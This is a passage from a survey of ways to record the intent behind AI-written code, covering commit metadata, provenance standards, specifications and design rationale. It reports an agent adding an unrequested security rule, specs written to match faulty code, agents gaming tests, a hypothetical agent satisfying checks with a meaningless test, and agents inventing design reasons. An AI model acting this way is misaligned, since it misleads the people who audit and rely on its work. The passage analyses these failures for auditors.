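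Existing practice often records less. The Apache Software Foundation's *Commit messages for AI-assisted code* gives sample messages that its projects can adopt or change. One contains the line "Generated-by: Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and a description of the new function, but not the prompt. Another states that a person edited code from GitHub Copilot and added the error cases for empty and cut-off input by hand. This is useful evidence of who made a particular choice, and most automatic records would show it only as a few lines marked human. The tool agentdiff falls between the two approaches. For each commit, it stores the agent, the model, the exact lines and an excerpt of the prompt, which may not include the sentence the auditor needs.

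Long prompts make commit messages hard to read, so Spinellis offers Git notes as an alternative. But notes are easier to lose than commit messages, because Git does not send them to other copies of the project by default. The guide *Using git notes for AI context* lists separate commands for sending and fetching them. It also warns that a rebase does not carry notes over to the new commits unless the developer has changed a setting. Spinellis proposes a notes category called "ai", but Git AI already stores its line lists under that name, so a team that wanted both would have to rename one of them.

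### Linking each change to a failed test

All of these schemes attach their records to commits, but an agent may write and repair a piece of code several times before a commit. *TraceCoder* (Alssadi, Syed and colleagues, 2026) presents a coding agent that stores each of those repairs with the test failure that prompted it.

TraceCoder asks a model to write a program from a description of the problem. It then asks for tests, each with an expected result, and runs them. When a test fails, a model receives the description, the failing test, its output and the current code, and returns a corrected version with an explanation of the cause. TraceCoder compares the two versions and adds a database entry for each small piece of code that changed. The entry names the test and the round of repair and includes the text of the failure. A second entry contains the model's explanation. The failure text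 is better evidence than the explanation because it comes directly from the test run.

TraceCoder gives each snippet a short text key, and sorting the keys gives the order of the code. A snippet inserted between keys 0 and 1 receives the key 0V, and the existing keys do not change. Line numbers would not identify snippets reliably, because inserting one line shifts all the lines below it. When a repair replaces a snippet, TraceCoder keeps the old one, marks it inactive and links the new one to it. An auditor can reconstruct the file as it stood after any round and find the failure that led the agent to delete code.

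Alssadi and colleagues tried the system on 30 small Python exercises, such as converting numbers to Roman numerals. Grok-3-beta wrote the code and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the tests. The researchers report that 18 programs passed the first set of tests without repair, two needed one round of repair, and ten used all six permitted rounds. On average, 30.0% of the snippets in a program had at least one recorded failure.

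An earlier trial used Gemini 2.0 Flash for both jobs and completed 20 exercises, with an average of 20.7%. Alssadi and colleagues attribute the difference to having a second model write the tests. That is plausible, but the trials also differed in coding model, number of tests and version of TraceCoder. The figures are also not entirely consistent, as seven of the 18 programs listed as needing no repair have recorded failures for a quarter of their snippets.

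The percentage measures how much of the code has a history, not how often the history would answer an auditor's question. Alssadi and colleagues acknowledge that an entry may be uninformative, for example if a repair only changed the formatting. They also treat a missing entry as a sign that the model wrote the snippet correctly the first time, but it could equally mean that no test examined the snippet. In the payment code, the step that drops a payment would have no entry unless a test had checked what happens to the customer's money.

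When an entry exists, it leads back to a test that a model wrote, and in several runs the test's expected result was wrong. An entry can also omit the reason for a change. In one of the paper's case studies, which are illustrations and not exact accounts of runs, a repair replaced a calculator program's call to Python's built-in eval function with 32 lines of new code. The entry for those lines names a test about the order of arithmetic operations, but the repairing model replaced eval because of a security rule that it had introduced without being asked. An auditor would learn of the rule only if the model's explanation mentioned it.

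Most of the databases took up only 36 to 128 kilobytes, although one grew to more than five megabytes. These sizes may not hold for larger projects, since every exercise was a program in a single file.

### Scientific workflows

A laboratory may have no single project history to attach a record to. Its data can pass through instruments, simulations and AI agents on several computers, and an error may become visible long after it occurred. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by extending PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard for describing where data came from. PROV represents a history as a network of data, activities, and the people or programs responsible for them. PROV-AGENT adds AI agents, the tools they run, each call to a model, the prompt, the response, and the model's name and settings.

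A programmer adds one line of code above each function that the agent can use, and the system then records the function's inputs and outputs whenever it runs. A second component sits between the program and the AI model and stores every prompt and response. The system links these to its other records, so a prompt is part of the same network as a sensor reading that went into it.

Souza and colleagues apply the method to a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. For each layer, a physics simulation uses sensor readings to predict the effects of different settings for later layers. Another program scores the options, and an agent asks GPT-4o to choose one. Each choice becomes an input to the next, so a bad early choice can affect many later layers.

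If the choice for layer 2 looks odd, a user can trace it back to the exact prompt and response, the scores, the simulation and the original readings, and forward to every later choice that depended on it. When the paper appeared, the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished, so Souza and colleagues demonstrated these searches on a workflow that imitates the printer's. They show that the information can be retrieved, but they do not test whether people who use it find the right cause.

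The network shows what led to a choice much better than it shows what anyone wanted from it. To find the reasoning behind a choice, the user retrieves the model's response and the scores it received. The network would show why the laboratory scored the options as it did, or which faults the laboratory would accept in the finished part, only if someone had written this into the prompt or the description of the experiment.

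### Images, recordings and documents

Content Credentials are signed records that accompany images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). According to C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), a tool writes statements about the file, uses a hash to tie them to the file's exact contents, and signs them. The tool can embed the signed record in the file or store it separately.

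The statements must record whether the tool created the file or opened an existing one. If a model generated the file, they also give the time, the name of the tool and a standard code for the type of source, such as the code for media made entirely by a trained model. Another statement can name the model and give the degree of human oversight, such as "prompt_guided". Tools can also mark where AI changed the file. C2PA's examples include the rectangle in a photograph where an editor removed a tree, three paragraphs of a report, and fifteen seconds of a video in which AI replaced a speaker's face.

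All of this describes how someone made the file, not why, though prompts are a partial exception. The standard lets a tool store them as inputs to the file, together with reference images, the random seed and "negative prompts", which tell the model what to leave out. A negative prompt directly records a limit on the work, which most of the other schemes would preserve only in a transcript. But a prompt to remove a tree would not show whether the user found the tree distracting or wanted to hide where the photographer was standing.

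Storing the prompts is optional. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, limits the check of a record to whether its statements belong to the file, are correctly formed and have not been tampered with. The check does not cover whether the information is good or bad. A generated image can therefore pass with no instructions attached, just as a minimal Agent Trace record can.

Publishers also have a reason to leave prompts out, because a prompt may contain personal or confidential information that anyone who downloads the image could read. C2PA advises that tools get the prompt writer's consent before embedding the prompt. An organisation that expects an audit could keep the prompts in a separate file and publish the image without them.

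## Specifications as the statement of intent, and how they drift from the code

In spec-driven development, someone writes a specification, or spec, and the agent then writes code from it. The spec is more orderly than a session transcript, which preserves everything the developer typed, including the false starts. If people keep the spec accurate, an auditor can learn from a few pages what might otherwise take hundreds of messages.

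The request "Add photo sharing to my app" leaves the agent to choose the file formats, the size limit and the permissions. In *Spec-Driven Development*, Piskala (2026) contrasts this request with a spec that allows JPEG and PNG photos of up to 10 megabytes and lets only the uploader delete them. Suppose the finished app also lets administrators delete photos. An auditor with only the request couldn't tell whether anyone objected to that, but the spec rules it out.

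Before AI, software teams wrote specs mostly for other people to consult. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (Breaux and Singhal, 2026) describes how specs have become operational input for coding agents. A spec used this way is better evidence of intent than an ordinary requirements document because the model received it as part of its input.

Tools such as GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro divide the work into stages. The developer describes a feature, and the agent drafts a spec with acceptance criteria, the conditions the result must meet to count as correct. The agent then drafts a technical plan and a list of tasks, and writes the code task by task. The developer is supposed to review each document before the agent goes on to the next.

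### Specs for one task, specs kept up to date, and specs that generate the code

Teams differ in what they do with the spec once the code exists. Böckeler (2025) tried three tools in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* and distinguished three levels of practice, which Piskala later defined more fully.

| Level | What happens after the agent writes the code | What an auditor may find a year later |
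|---|---|---|
| Spec-first | The team discards the spec or stops updating it | Nothing, or what the team wanted at the start |
| Spec-anchored | The team updates the spec whenever the intended behaviour changes, and tests derived from it check the code | What the team wants now |
| Spec-as-source | People edit only the spec, and a tool regenerates the code | The document that produced the current code |

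Böckeler found that every approach was at least spec-first, but that tools were often vague about what should happen to the spec later. Spec Kit's publicity described specs as living documents, but the tool created a new branch (a separate line of development) for each spec. This suggested to her that a spec lasted only as long as a single change.

Before relying on a team's specs, an auditor has to find out which practice the team followed, because a file written for one task and then forgotten can look exactly like one maintained for years.

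### The case for treating the spec as the program

Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, argues that the spec is the real program and the code only a product of it. He had a language model write a 926-word spec for a small coding agent, covering its commands, error handling and tool-calling loop. He gave the spec to Claude Code with the instruction "implement the spec in a single python file", and it produced a working agent. He then gave that agent the same spec and instruction, and it produced a second one that also worked. He checked both by hand against the spec.

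Monperrus compares an agent that rebuilds code from a spec to a compiler that can compile itself, which compiler writers have long regarded as a milestone. If an agent can rebuild the code at any time, the spec is the part worth preserving. Improving the program means improving the spec, and an error in the spec will reappear in every version built from it. He therefore wants teams to review specs instead of generated code, and suggests that they may treat the code as a build product, which they can reconstruct when needed without tracking every change.

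This is attractive for audits because one engineer can read 926 words in under five minutes, and nobody has to infer the program's purpose from thousands of lines of code. Piskala adds that regeneration eliminates drift between spec and code "by design", because nobody edits the code by hand. Car makers already do something similar when they generate certified C code from models built in the engineering tool Simulink.

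The argument is weaker when a language model generates the code. Böckeler generated code several times from one spec and got different results, even though the spec described only one file. She had to keep making the spec more specific to get repeatable code. Regeneration stops people from changing the code without changing the spec, but it doesn't stop the model from misreading the spec or filling its gaps in a new way.

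Suppose the spec for the payment code requires three attempts but omits what should happen if they all fail. The code from one run might drop the payment, while the code from another might set it aside for staff. Both versions satisfy the spec. Monperrus advises writers to treat behaviour the spec doesn't describe as intentionally undefined, but an auditor can't assume a gap was intentional.

Monperrus also proposes a test for such gaps. A team gives the spec to two engineers or two independent models and compares the visible behaviour of the resulting programs. If the programs treat the payment differently after the third failure, the spec did not settle what should happen then. An auditor could run the same test long after the event, although the programs may agree only because both engineers or models made the same assumption about something the spec left out.

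A team needs to keep the exact code that ran, even if it regards the spec as the real program, because that code is the evidence of what its customers used. Monperrus recommends using a fixed model version and recording the full generation run, partly because a compromised model could insert the same flaw into every version of the code without leaving a trace in the spec. He leaves open whether the approach works for specs of 10,000 or 100,000 words, although he cites one published project with a spec of about 34,900 words.

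### How people write specs in practice

Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, compared what the makers of these tools recommend with what people do. They interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built such tools, and analysed 99 relevant Reddit posts and comments. They also assembled SpecMine, a corpus of 470,795 spec files from 73,030 public GitHub repositories (a repository is a project's stored files and their history).

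Much of the corpus consists of experiments, homework and copied templates. The detailed analysis therefore covers only repositories with a recognised tool, an open-source licence, at least ten stars from other users and at least ten commits that touched specs. This left 266 repositories with 36,890 spec files, including 13 repositories from a separate search for Kiro, which names its files differently. One tool, OpenSpec, accounts for 78.4% of the files, so the figures mostly describe its users.

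Of the files with a recorded history, 98.3% have a single author. Nearly all the people interviewed supplied the intent, had agents draft the specs, and reviewed the drafts, so the author's name is weak evidence of who decided what a spec contains. Seven participants read specs in full, seven skimmed them or read parts, and five left most of the review to other agents. An auditor therefore can't assume that a person read an approved spec closely.

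The repositories contain little sign of discussion either. Bots wrote 68.5% of the 1,731 comments on specific lines of specs, and 210 of the 266 repositories had no such comments at all. People may have discussed the specs in meetings or chat, which the study could not observe.

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that 77.6% of the specs contain implementation detail, meaning they describe how to build the software as well as what it should do. The estimate comes from a language model that labeled a sample of 1,000 specs and had to quote the text supporting each label. Three quarters of the specs with implementation detail name things such as classes, functions, files and library versions. Implementation detail can help an agent that doesn't know the project, but it goes out of date quickly. If a developer renames a function, a spec that uses the old name becomes inaccurate even though the intent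 hasn't changed.

Only one commit is recorded for 81.5% of the spec files, but Agarwal and colleagues warn that commit counts cannot show how many specs went out of date. Their data lose a file's earlier history when someone moves it, and OpenSpec moves every completed change into an archive. Combining several commits into one also hides revisions. Even a complete count would not identify outdated specs, since a spec with one commit may still be accurate and a second commit may only have fixed a typo. To find them, someone would have to check whether the behaviour described in each spec had changed while the spec had not.

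### Specs that agents write, and specs that come after the code

A university course in Brazil produced a more detailed record. In *Is This Code Mine?*, Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro (2026) studied 18 pairs of students who had one week to build an application with agents. The students had to commit a dated spec before the code it described, and label each commit with the agent and the spec behind it.

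Agents committed 191 of the 277 specs, or 69%. The students declared only three as handwritten and left the origin of the other 83 unstated. Some prompts were detailed, but one was just "you can write the spec". Only a third of the 33 students who answered a survey agreed that the spec was truly theirs. When an agent expands a few words into several pages, most of the requirements may be guesses that the student accepted, and the prompt is better evidence of what the student intended.

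In a one-week student assignment, Pinto and colleagues could trace only 39% of the added lines of code to an existing spec. That share would probably be different in ordinary projects, because three teams had padded their code with tens of thousands of useless lines to reach a size target. Students edited just 12% of the specs after starting to implement them, though one week left little time for the intended behaviour to change.

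One team had written no specs until the last day. A student then asked the agent for specs that would appear to date from the start of the project, and the team replaced its commit history, which had 39 commits and no specs, with one that had 75 commits. Of these, 22 added specs, and three of those were dated before the repository existed. The researchers discovered this from GitHub's activity log, which the students could not edit.

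The order in which the spec and the code are written matters because a spec written after the code may only describe what the code does. Students added 14% of the specs in the same commit as the code, even without any attempt to deceive. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specs in a mathematical notation that a program can check against code. When the code was wrong, models sometimes wrote a spec that matched the faulty code instead of the stated requirement, so the checking program accepted the fault. This was less common than other failures, but it is especially dangerous for audits because the spec and the code then agree.

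### A 30-minute limit in the spec and 60 minutes in the code

Most of the people Agarwal and colleagues interviewed reported that specs and code had diverged. The researchers distinguish two ways this happens. In implementation drift, the agent departs from the spec while carrying it out. In spec decay, someone later changes the code without updating the spec.

Their example is a website that logs users out after a period of inactivity. The spec sets the limit at 30 minutes, but the code sets it at 60. Two different histories could have led to this mismatch.

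| | Implementation drift | Spec decay |
|---|---|---|
| January | The spec sets 30 minutes; the agent writes 60 | The spec sets 30 minutes; the agent writes 30 |
| June | Nobody has noticed | The product manager decides on 60; the agent changes the code, but nobody updates the spec |
| What the auditor finds | Spec 30, code 60 | Spec 30, code 60 |
| What needs correcting | The code | The spec |

A program that compares the spec with the code finds the same two numbers in both cases, so it can report that they differ but not which one people wanted. Agarwal and colleagues make the same point about scheduled reviews by agents and about automatic tests.

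The code's history helps but doesn't always answer the question. If the limit was 60 from the first commit, the agent probably departed from the spec, unless the developer told it to use 60 during the session. If the limit began at 30 and changed in June, the spec is probably out of date, unless the agent changed the limit without being asked while working on something else. In either case, the auditor needs the instruction that led to the commit introducing the 60. This is one reason to keep session transcripts even when a project has a good spec.

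Work can depart from a document and still do what people want. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) tested agents that spend hours building browser games, and used a language model to judge samples of their work against the initial plan. On large tasks, one model followed the plan in every sampled step at first, but in only 91.4% of sampled steps in the last quarter of the run. Nearly all of the unplanned work still served the goal, and it had typically been approved after the agent wrote the plan. An auditor who had only the plan would have counted these steps as errors.

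Specs often start to drift from the code when developers make changes that seem too small for a spec. For example, if a developer raised the number of payment attempts from three to five during an outage, the spec might still require three. Many of the practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' study used specs for large features but fixed bugs by prompting the agent without one. One said an urgent repair to a live system left no time for the whole process. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that 82% of the specs in their sample describe new features and 16.5% describe fixes (a spec can do both).

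An outdated spec can also introduce new errors. *Codified Context* (2026) describes an agent that read an outdated spec for a game's combat system and based its damage calculations on data fields the developers had since replaced. The code looked correct, and only testing revealed the mistake. Similarly, an agent that reads the old 30-minute limit might "correct" the code from 60 back to 30. The code would then match the spec and pass a consistency check, but the website would no longer do what the product manager had decided.

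Some outdated text is easier to identify. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) studied instructions that direct agents to files which developers have since moved. A script can find the path, confirm from the project's history that the file used to be there, and check that it no longer is. The instruction must be what is outdated, because anyone can verify the file's location. The logout limit can't be verified this way because its correct value depends on a decision.

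### Which spec applied on a past date

Agarwal and colleagues found three ways of handling specs after the work is done. Some practitioners keep a living spec, which they revise to match the current intended behaviour. Others keep change records, adding a new document for every change and leaving the old ones in place. A few discard their specs and rely on tests, an issue tracker or other documentation. Most of the tool makers kept living specs, while the tool users were divided.

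The tools differ as well. By October 2026, Kiro's documentation described a living spec for each feature, while Spec Kit let the team choose whether to keep one. OpenSpec keeps both living specs (6,644 across its repositories in the sample) and archived changes (19,067).

An audit usually concerns something that happened in the past. Suppose that an administrator's session stayed open for 50 minutes on 20 July, and that the auditor looks into it the following February. The project made three changes to the rule:

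| Date | Change record | Living spec after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Log users out after 30 minutes | 30 minutes for everyone |
| 2 June | Raise the limit to 60 minutes | 60 minutes for everyone |
| 15 September | Lower the limit for administrators to 15 minutes | 60 minutes; administrators 15 |

The auditor needs the spec as it stood on 20 July, when the 50-minute session was within the limit. The living spec in February includes an administrator limit that did not exist in July, and the session lasted more than three times as long as that limit allows.

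The auditor can recover the July version of the living spec from version control, provided that the team committed each revision and did not later merge those commits or lose track of the file by renaming it. The auditor can also rebuild that version by applying the change records in order up to 20 July. This works only if the records are complete, and it becomes laborious when hundreds of changes affect one another. Where possible, the auditor should do both, because a mismatch would reveal a missing record or an unrecorded edit.

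If only one form is likely to survive outside version control, the change records are more useful for an audit, since the living spec no longer contains the July rule. In everyday work, however, an agent that searches the project may find old records and follow a rule that no longer applies. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend giving agents the living spec and keeping the history available for people who investigate earlier decisions. They also note that most archived records describe what changed but not why.

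The auditor also has to match the spec to the version of the code that was running on 20 July. The latest spec file saved before that date may describe a different version. OpenSpec merges a change into the living spec only when the change is complete, so the new code may exist alongside the old spec for a while. The website may also have started using the new code days after the commit. Neither form of spec will contain an urgent fix that somebody made without updating the spec.

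### What the Spec Growth Engine checks

Since people forget to update specs, some developers want software to block changes that make the spec and code disagree. *Codified Context* includes a simple check that warns the agent at the start of a session if recent commits changed source files but not the spec for that part of the system. The check also flags commits that don't require a spec update, such as those that tidy the code without changing its behaviour.

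In *The Spec Growth Engine*, Grabowski (2026) proposes a stricter system that divides a program into parts and gives each part one spec file. The file contains a contract, which states what the rest of the program can rely on the part to do, as well as acceptance criteria and a list of the other parts that the part may use. It also lists the part's code files and records how far the work has progressed.

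*Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026) describes three checks that can run before every commit. The checks do not use a language model, and they always give the same result for the same files.

1. The "validate" check confirms that the spec files are well formed and fit together. For example, every part that a spec lists as a dependency must exist and have a contract.
2. The "drift" check reads the import statements in the code, which show where one file uses another. It blocks the commit if the code uses a part that its spec does not list. It also reports code files that belong to no spec.
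3. The "lifecycle" check looks at each part's status. A part can count as "verified" only if the engine has recorded passing tests for its acceptance criteria, and any later change cancels that result until the tests pass again.

Suppose the contract for the payment code requires that no failed payment disappear without notice. An agent adds the step that drops a payment after three attempts, and imports the customer accounts module to write a log entry. The spec does not list that module, so the drift check blocks the commit. The block is useful because the import gave the payment code unplanned access to customer data.

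The agent then adds the accounts module to the list of dependencies, a change that does not require a person's approval. It also writes a test for the promise about failed payments, but takes "notice" to mean an entry in a log file that no one reads. The test passes and all three checks now succeed, but payments still disappear without the customer or the staff hearing about it.

The engine misses this because it compares lists of dependencies, file names and recorded test results, and never checks what the contract means against what the code does. Only the test connects the code to the contract's promise, and the engine records that the test passed without checking whether it tests that promise. The engine would also miss the 60-minute logout limit unless someone had written a test that expected 30 minutes. Grabowski's first paper states that spec and code "may never diverge silently",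 but the checks support this only for the program's structure.

The engine can't determine whether new wording in the contract is stricter, looser or equivalent, so it treats any rewording of a promise that other parts rely on as a potentially breaking change and asks for a person's approval. In one trial, Grabowski shortened a spec from 55 lines to 50 without removing any promised operation, and the engine still classed the result as breaking. This precaution is sensible, but the engine may flag a harmless edit to the contract and still miss code that does the wrong thing.

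Grabowski illustrates the gap with a number-guessing game he built using the system. The code passed 43 tests and every check, but a language model then compared the project with the written goal and found three problems. The goal required the game to keep nothing between runs and never use the network, but no test would have failed if it had broken either rule. The goal also specified a message and an exit code for a particular case, and the contract mentioned neither. After a revision, the model reported that nothing showed the secret number varied, so a game with the same answer every time would have passed.

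The same model had written the specs and the code, so its review was less independent. The trials also used small programs, and Grabowski does not measure how often the engine prevents errors in a large project.

For an auditor, the engine's records may be as valuable as its checks. The engine stores each spec as someone last accepted it and can show the wording before and after a change. Each permission to break a rule has a named owner and an expiry date. If the user lets a reviewing model make decisions for them, the engine records those decisions as the model's and holds them for the user to confirm later. In one unsupervised run, the closing summary left out such a decision, but the record still contained it, and Grabowski has since fixed the summary.

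### Checks that try to compare meaning

Checking whether code does what a spec means requires interpreting the spec, either by writing tests from it or by reading it alongside the code. Agents can do both, but not yet reliably. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) tested four coding agents on turning written specs into automatic checks for 291 tasks. No agent produced faithful checks for more than 63% of the tasks. Some checks missed violations, and others raised false alarms because they were stricter than the spec. The agents used models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, and newer models may do better.

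A program can also pass its tests without fully meeting its spec. *SpecBench* (2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks with some tests visible and others hidden. High scores on the visible tests could substantially overstate how well the program met its spec, especially on longer tasks. Sometimes the agent had exploited the tests, but more often features that worked separately failed when combined.

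Asking a model to judge code directly can produce errors in the other direction. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models frequently rejected correct code as failing its requirements. *LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements* (2026) describes an industrial project on cybersecurity software for vehicles that tries to make such judgments easier to inspect. The project first converts the requirements into a narrower, explicit form, then compares the code with that form. A person can read the converted requirements to see how the model understood the originals, which a verdict of "pass" or "fail" would not show.

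None of these checks is independent if one agent writes the spec, the code and the test, because all three can share the same misunderstanding. Agarwal and colleagues report that most participants who set or checked the acceptance criteria themselves, or reviewed the agent's tests, did not describe verification as a problem. The researchers can't show that these human checks prevented any defects, but they at least give an auditor something to rely on, because a person has confirmed one exact statement, such as "staff receive an alert for every payment that fails three times", before the agent's code is judged against it.

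## What design-rationale research teaches about recording reasons

A spec can be accurate and up to date without giving a reason for anything in it. If the payment spec requires three attempts and the code makes three, an auditor can confirm that they agree but can't tell why the team chose three. The archived change records that Agarwal and colleagues examined mostly omit the reasons too.

A design rationale gives the reasons for a design decision, including the alternatives that the designers rejected. Researchers have worked on ways to record rationales since the 1970s, and *Design Rationale Management Research* (Lee, 1992) listed reviewing and justifying past decisions among the benefits. Researchers have mostly learned why people don't write their reasons down. Some of those obstacles are smaller when an AI agent does the writing.

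### From a question to a decision record

The planning theorist Horst Rittel developed an early scheme, the Issue Based Information System (IBIS), to structure arguments between people who see the same problem differently (Horner and Atwood, 2006, in *Design Rationale*). A rationale of this kind starts with a question, lists the options, gives the arguments for and against each, and ends with a choice.

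For the payment code, the question could be what the program should do after a third failed attempt. It could drop the payment, set it aside for staff, or ask the customer to pay again. Dropping it is simple but loses money without anyone noticing. Setting it aside loses nothing but gives staff a list to clear by hand. Asking the customer avoids both problems, though some customers will ignore the message. A spec would normally contain only the option the team chose.

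Many software teams now write such decisions down as architecture decision records, short text files that they keep with the code. Michael Nygard introduced the format in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011). Suppose the team had discussed the question in January, before the agent wrote any code. Its record could look like this:

| Part | What belongs there | Entry |
|---|---|---|
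| Title | A number and a short name | 7: Payments that fail three times |
| Context | The facts and pressures, in neutral language | The provider allows three attempts. Failed payments delay other customers' payments. Staff have no time to clear failures by hand. |
| Decision | The response, in full sentences | We will stop after the third attempt and email the customer a link to pay again. |
| Status | Proposed, accepted, deprecated or superseded | Accepted, 14 January |
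| Consequences | All the results, including unwelcome ones | Other payments no longer wait. Some customers will ignore the email, and we will lose those payments. |

The last entry is especially useful to an auditor, because it shows that the team foresaw the loss of some payments and accepted it.

If the provider raises its limit in June, the team writes a new record and marks record 7 as superseded, with a reference to its replacement. The old record stays in place and nobody reuses its number, so an auditor investigating a payment lost in March can find the decision that applied then.

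Nygard's template has no separate place for rejected options. Storey describes decision records as capturing "what was not done" as well as what was decided, but a team could fill in every part of the template without mentioning that it had considered setting payments aside for staff. Some later templates correct this. qhana-plugin-runner's *Use Markdown Architectural Decision Records*, a record from an open-source project, has a section for considered options, which lists Nygard's template among the formats the project did not choose.

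The early evidence for the format was encouraging but slight. Cognitect had used it for about three months, on projects that six to ten developers rotated through. All of them said they appreciated the context the records gave. The company did not compare these projects with others that had no records.

### A tidy account and what really happened

A decision record presents a decision as a reasoned response to known facts, but the real process is usually messier. Parnas and Clements (1986), in *A Rational Design Process*, argue that no software project has ever proceeded rationally from requirements to code. Clients don't know exactly what they want. Designers discover important details only while building and then have to backtrack. They also reuse old software to save money and favour ideas they already wanted to try.

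Parnas and Clements nevertheless advise teams to "fake" a rational process by writing the documents it would have produced. They compare this with mathematics, where the published proof is usually very different from the first one found, because readers care whether the theorem is true, not how its author struggled to prove it. If a later change makes a design document wrong, they advise rewriting it and every document that follows from it as if the change had been part of the original design.

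Parnas and Clements depart from the ideal in one way that helps an auditor. They have the team record every alternative it considered and rejected, along with the reasons for considering and rejecting each one. If information is missing, the team notes the gap where the information belongs. Parnas and Clements also want requirements to cover what the program should do when something goes wrong, and they complain that most requirements documents leave that to the programmer. The same thing happened in the payment example, where the programmer was an agent.

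The approach clearly helps with maintenance. Parnas and Clements cite a requirements document for aircraft software that Parnas helped write. They report that testers and developers were still using it years after the software entered service. A maintainer who wants to change the payment code needs an accurate description of the current design and the reasons for it, and gains little from reading about the false starts.

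An auditor may need a record of the false starts. Suppose that in January nobody had considered what should happen when a payment failed for the third time, and the agent chose to drop it. Customers complain in March. In April the team adds an email to the customer and, following Parnas and Clements, rewrites the design document as if the email had always been required. An auditor who compares January's code with that document in November will conclude that the agent ignored a requirement, when in fact the people responsible had overlooked the question and set no requirement. The rewritten document describes the design well but shifts the blame for the lost payments to the agent.

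Parnas and Clements are open about the method, unlike the student team that asked an agent for backdated specs, but the auditor is still misled. A team can avoid this by keeping unedited, dated decision records alongside the tidy document. The rejected alternatives need dates too, because otherwise an option first considered in April could appear to be one the team rejected in January.

### Why people seldom recorded their reasons

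In the 1980s, researchers expected software to make recording easy. Conklin, Selvin and colleagues (2003), in *Facilitated Hypertext for Collective Sensemaking*, look back on tools such as gIBIS, a graphical version of IBIS that Conklin helped build. Designers were supposed to enter their questions, options and decisions as they talked, but having to break each thought into separate items and give every item a name and a type interrupted their thinking. The resulting structures were also hard to change. A commercial successor, QuestMap, had a few long-term industrial users before it failed in the market.

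Horner and Atwood add that there is never a good time for designers to record their reasons. During routine work they see nothing worth recording, and when something goes wrong they need all their attention for the problem, even though later readers are most likely to ask about the decisions they make then. If they wait until afterwards, they may no longer remember what they considered.

The person who writes the record also gets little out of it. MIT CSAIL's *Design Rationale* observes that a designer already knows how the artifact works and why, so the record benefits whoever comes later. Grudin (1988), in *Why CSCW Applications Fail*, had found the same imbalance in other software for groups. Automatic meeting scheduling, for example, saved time for the manager who called the meeting, but only if all the subordinates kept electronic calendars they did not otherwise want, and most of them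 didn't keep one.

Some omissions are deliberate. According to Horner and Atwood, designers may not want their deliberations scrutinized later, and people who have worked around an official procedure have a reason not to document the workaround. This is a particular problem for audits, because the purpose of the record is to allow scrutiny.

A team that writes down its reasons may still omit the ones readers need. Horner and Atwood cite Karsenty's study of meetings in which designers evaluated existing designs. Questions about rationale were by far the most common, but the rationale documents answered only 41% of them. Writers can't easily predict what someone will ask later, and they have little reason to keep recording their reasons if nobody consults the records.

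The evidence for these obstacles comes more from experience and argument than from measurement. The review *Design rationale: Researching under uncertainty* (2008) concluded that, after more than 30 years of research, nobody knew how useful rationales were or whether they were worth collecting. Many of the projects, perhaps most, had received little or no empirical evaluation.

Conklin and colleagues concluded that recording has to help people immediately. In Compendium, their later approach, a trained facilitator enters the discussion into a map on a shared screen and keeps checking the entries with the group. The participants can concentrate on the decision and correct the map while they still remember what they meant. An agent could do the facilitator's job, but it would need to check the entries with the group as well as write them.

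### What an agent removes, and what it adds

| Obstacle | What the agent can take over | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of writing | Drafting the record from the session | Someone has to check the draft |
| Interruption | Taking notes while the developer works | The agent must ask about reasons that nobody typed |
| Writers pay, later readers benefit | Most of the writer's effort | Readers have more text to get through |
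| Fear of scrutiny | Very little | Developers may keep awkward reasons out of the session |
| Records nobody consults | Searching old records before each change | The records may not contain the answer |

The largest gain is that recording reasons takes less effort. The benefits are also split more evenly between writers and readers, because a developer who starts a new session is helped immediately if the agent can read why earlier decisions were made.

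But when writing takes little effort, the imbalance can reverse. Grudin describes how this happened with recorded voice messages. The sender saves time because speaking is faster than typing, but the recipient can't skim the message. Similarly, an agent can write a five-page rationale for every small change, and the auditor then has to find the one sentence that matters. Horner and Atwood had already warned that reducing designers' effort often shifts the work to reviewers, who may then find the record too incomplete or inaccurate to use.

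The more serious new problem is that the agent can invent reasons, as a practitioner warned in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues. Suppose the developer never discussed what should happen after the third failure, and at the end of the session asks the agent for a decision record. The agent reads the finished code and writes, "We considered setting failed payments aside for staff but rejected this because of the workload." Nobody had considered that option, but the reason is sensible enough that the developer might agree with it, and an auditor would take the sentence as evidence of a real decision.

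Nygard's format makes this worse because it states decisions in the form "We will ...". Readers may take "we" to mean the team that made the decision, and not realize that an agent wrote the sentence and no person decided.

Storey warns teams not to let AI write explanations of a system the team doesn't understand, because the documents then make it look as if the team does. There is little evidence on how often agents invent design reasons. Leith's accuracy figures don't show this, because they cover explanations that someone can check against the program. A claim about why a team rejected an option can only be checked against what people said at the time.

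An agent-written record should link each reason to the dated message or note in which a person gave it. If the agent finds no such source, it should write "reason not recorded", though it could still offer a guess and identify it as its own. Even a reason the agent gave while working may not be what determined its output. Faithfulness tests try to establish whether it was.

### Abductive Vibe Coding

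In *Abductive Vibe Coding (Extended Abstract)*, Murphy, Babikian and Chechik (2026) propose a way to use an agent's explanation without trusting it. "Vibe coding" means having an AI model generate the code, and abduction is reasoning by forming hypotheses. They assume the agent has no reliable information about the world, the program or the engineer's needs, and can only suggest statements that, if true, would make the code adequate.

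In one example, Alice is developing software that helps a financial firm detect money laundering. She asks an agent for a program that gives each account a risk score, decides whether to flag it, clear it or send it for review, and lists the reasons for the score. The logic should follow good practice in the field, and the reasons should contain no speculation or accusations. A program can't fully verify that the logic and the reasons meet these requirements.

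The agent starts with the claim that the code meets Alice's specification and breaks it into smaller claims. Each step has the form

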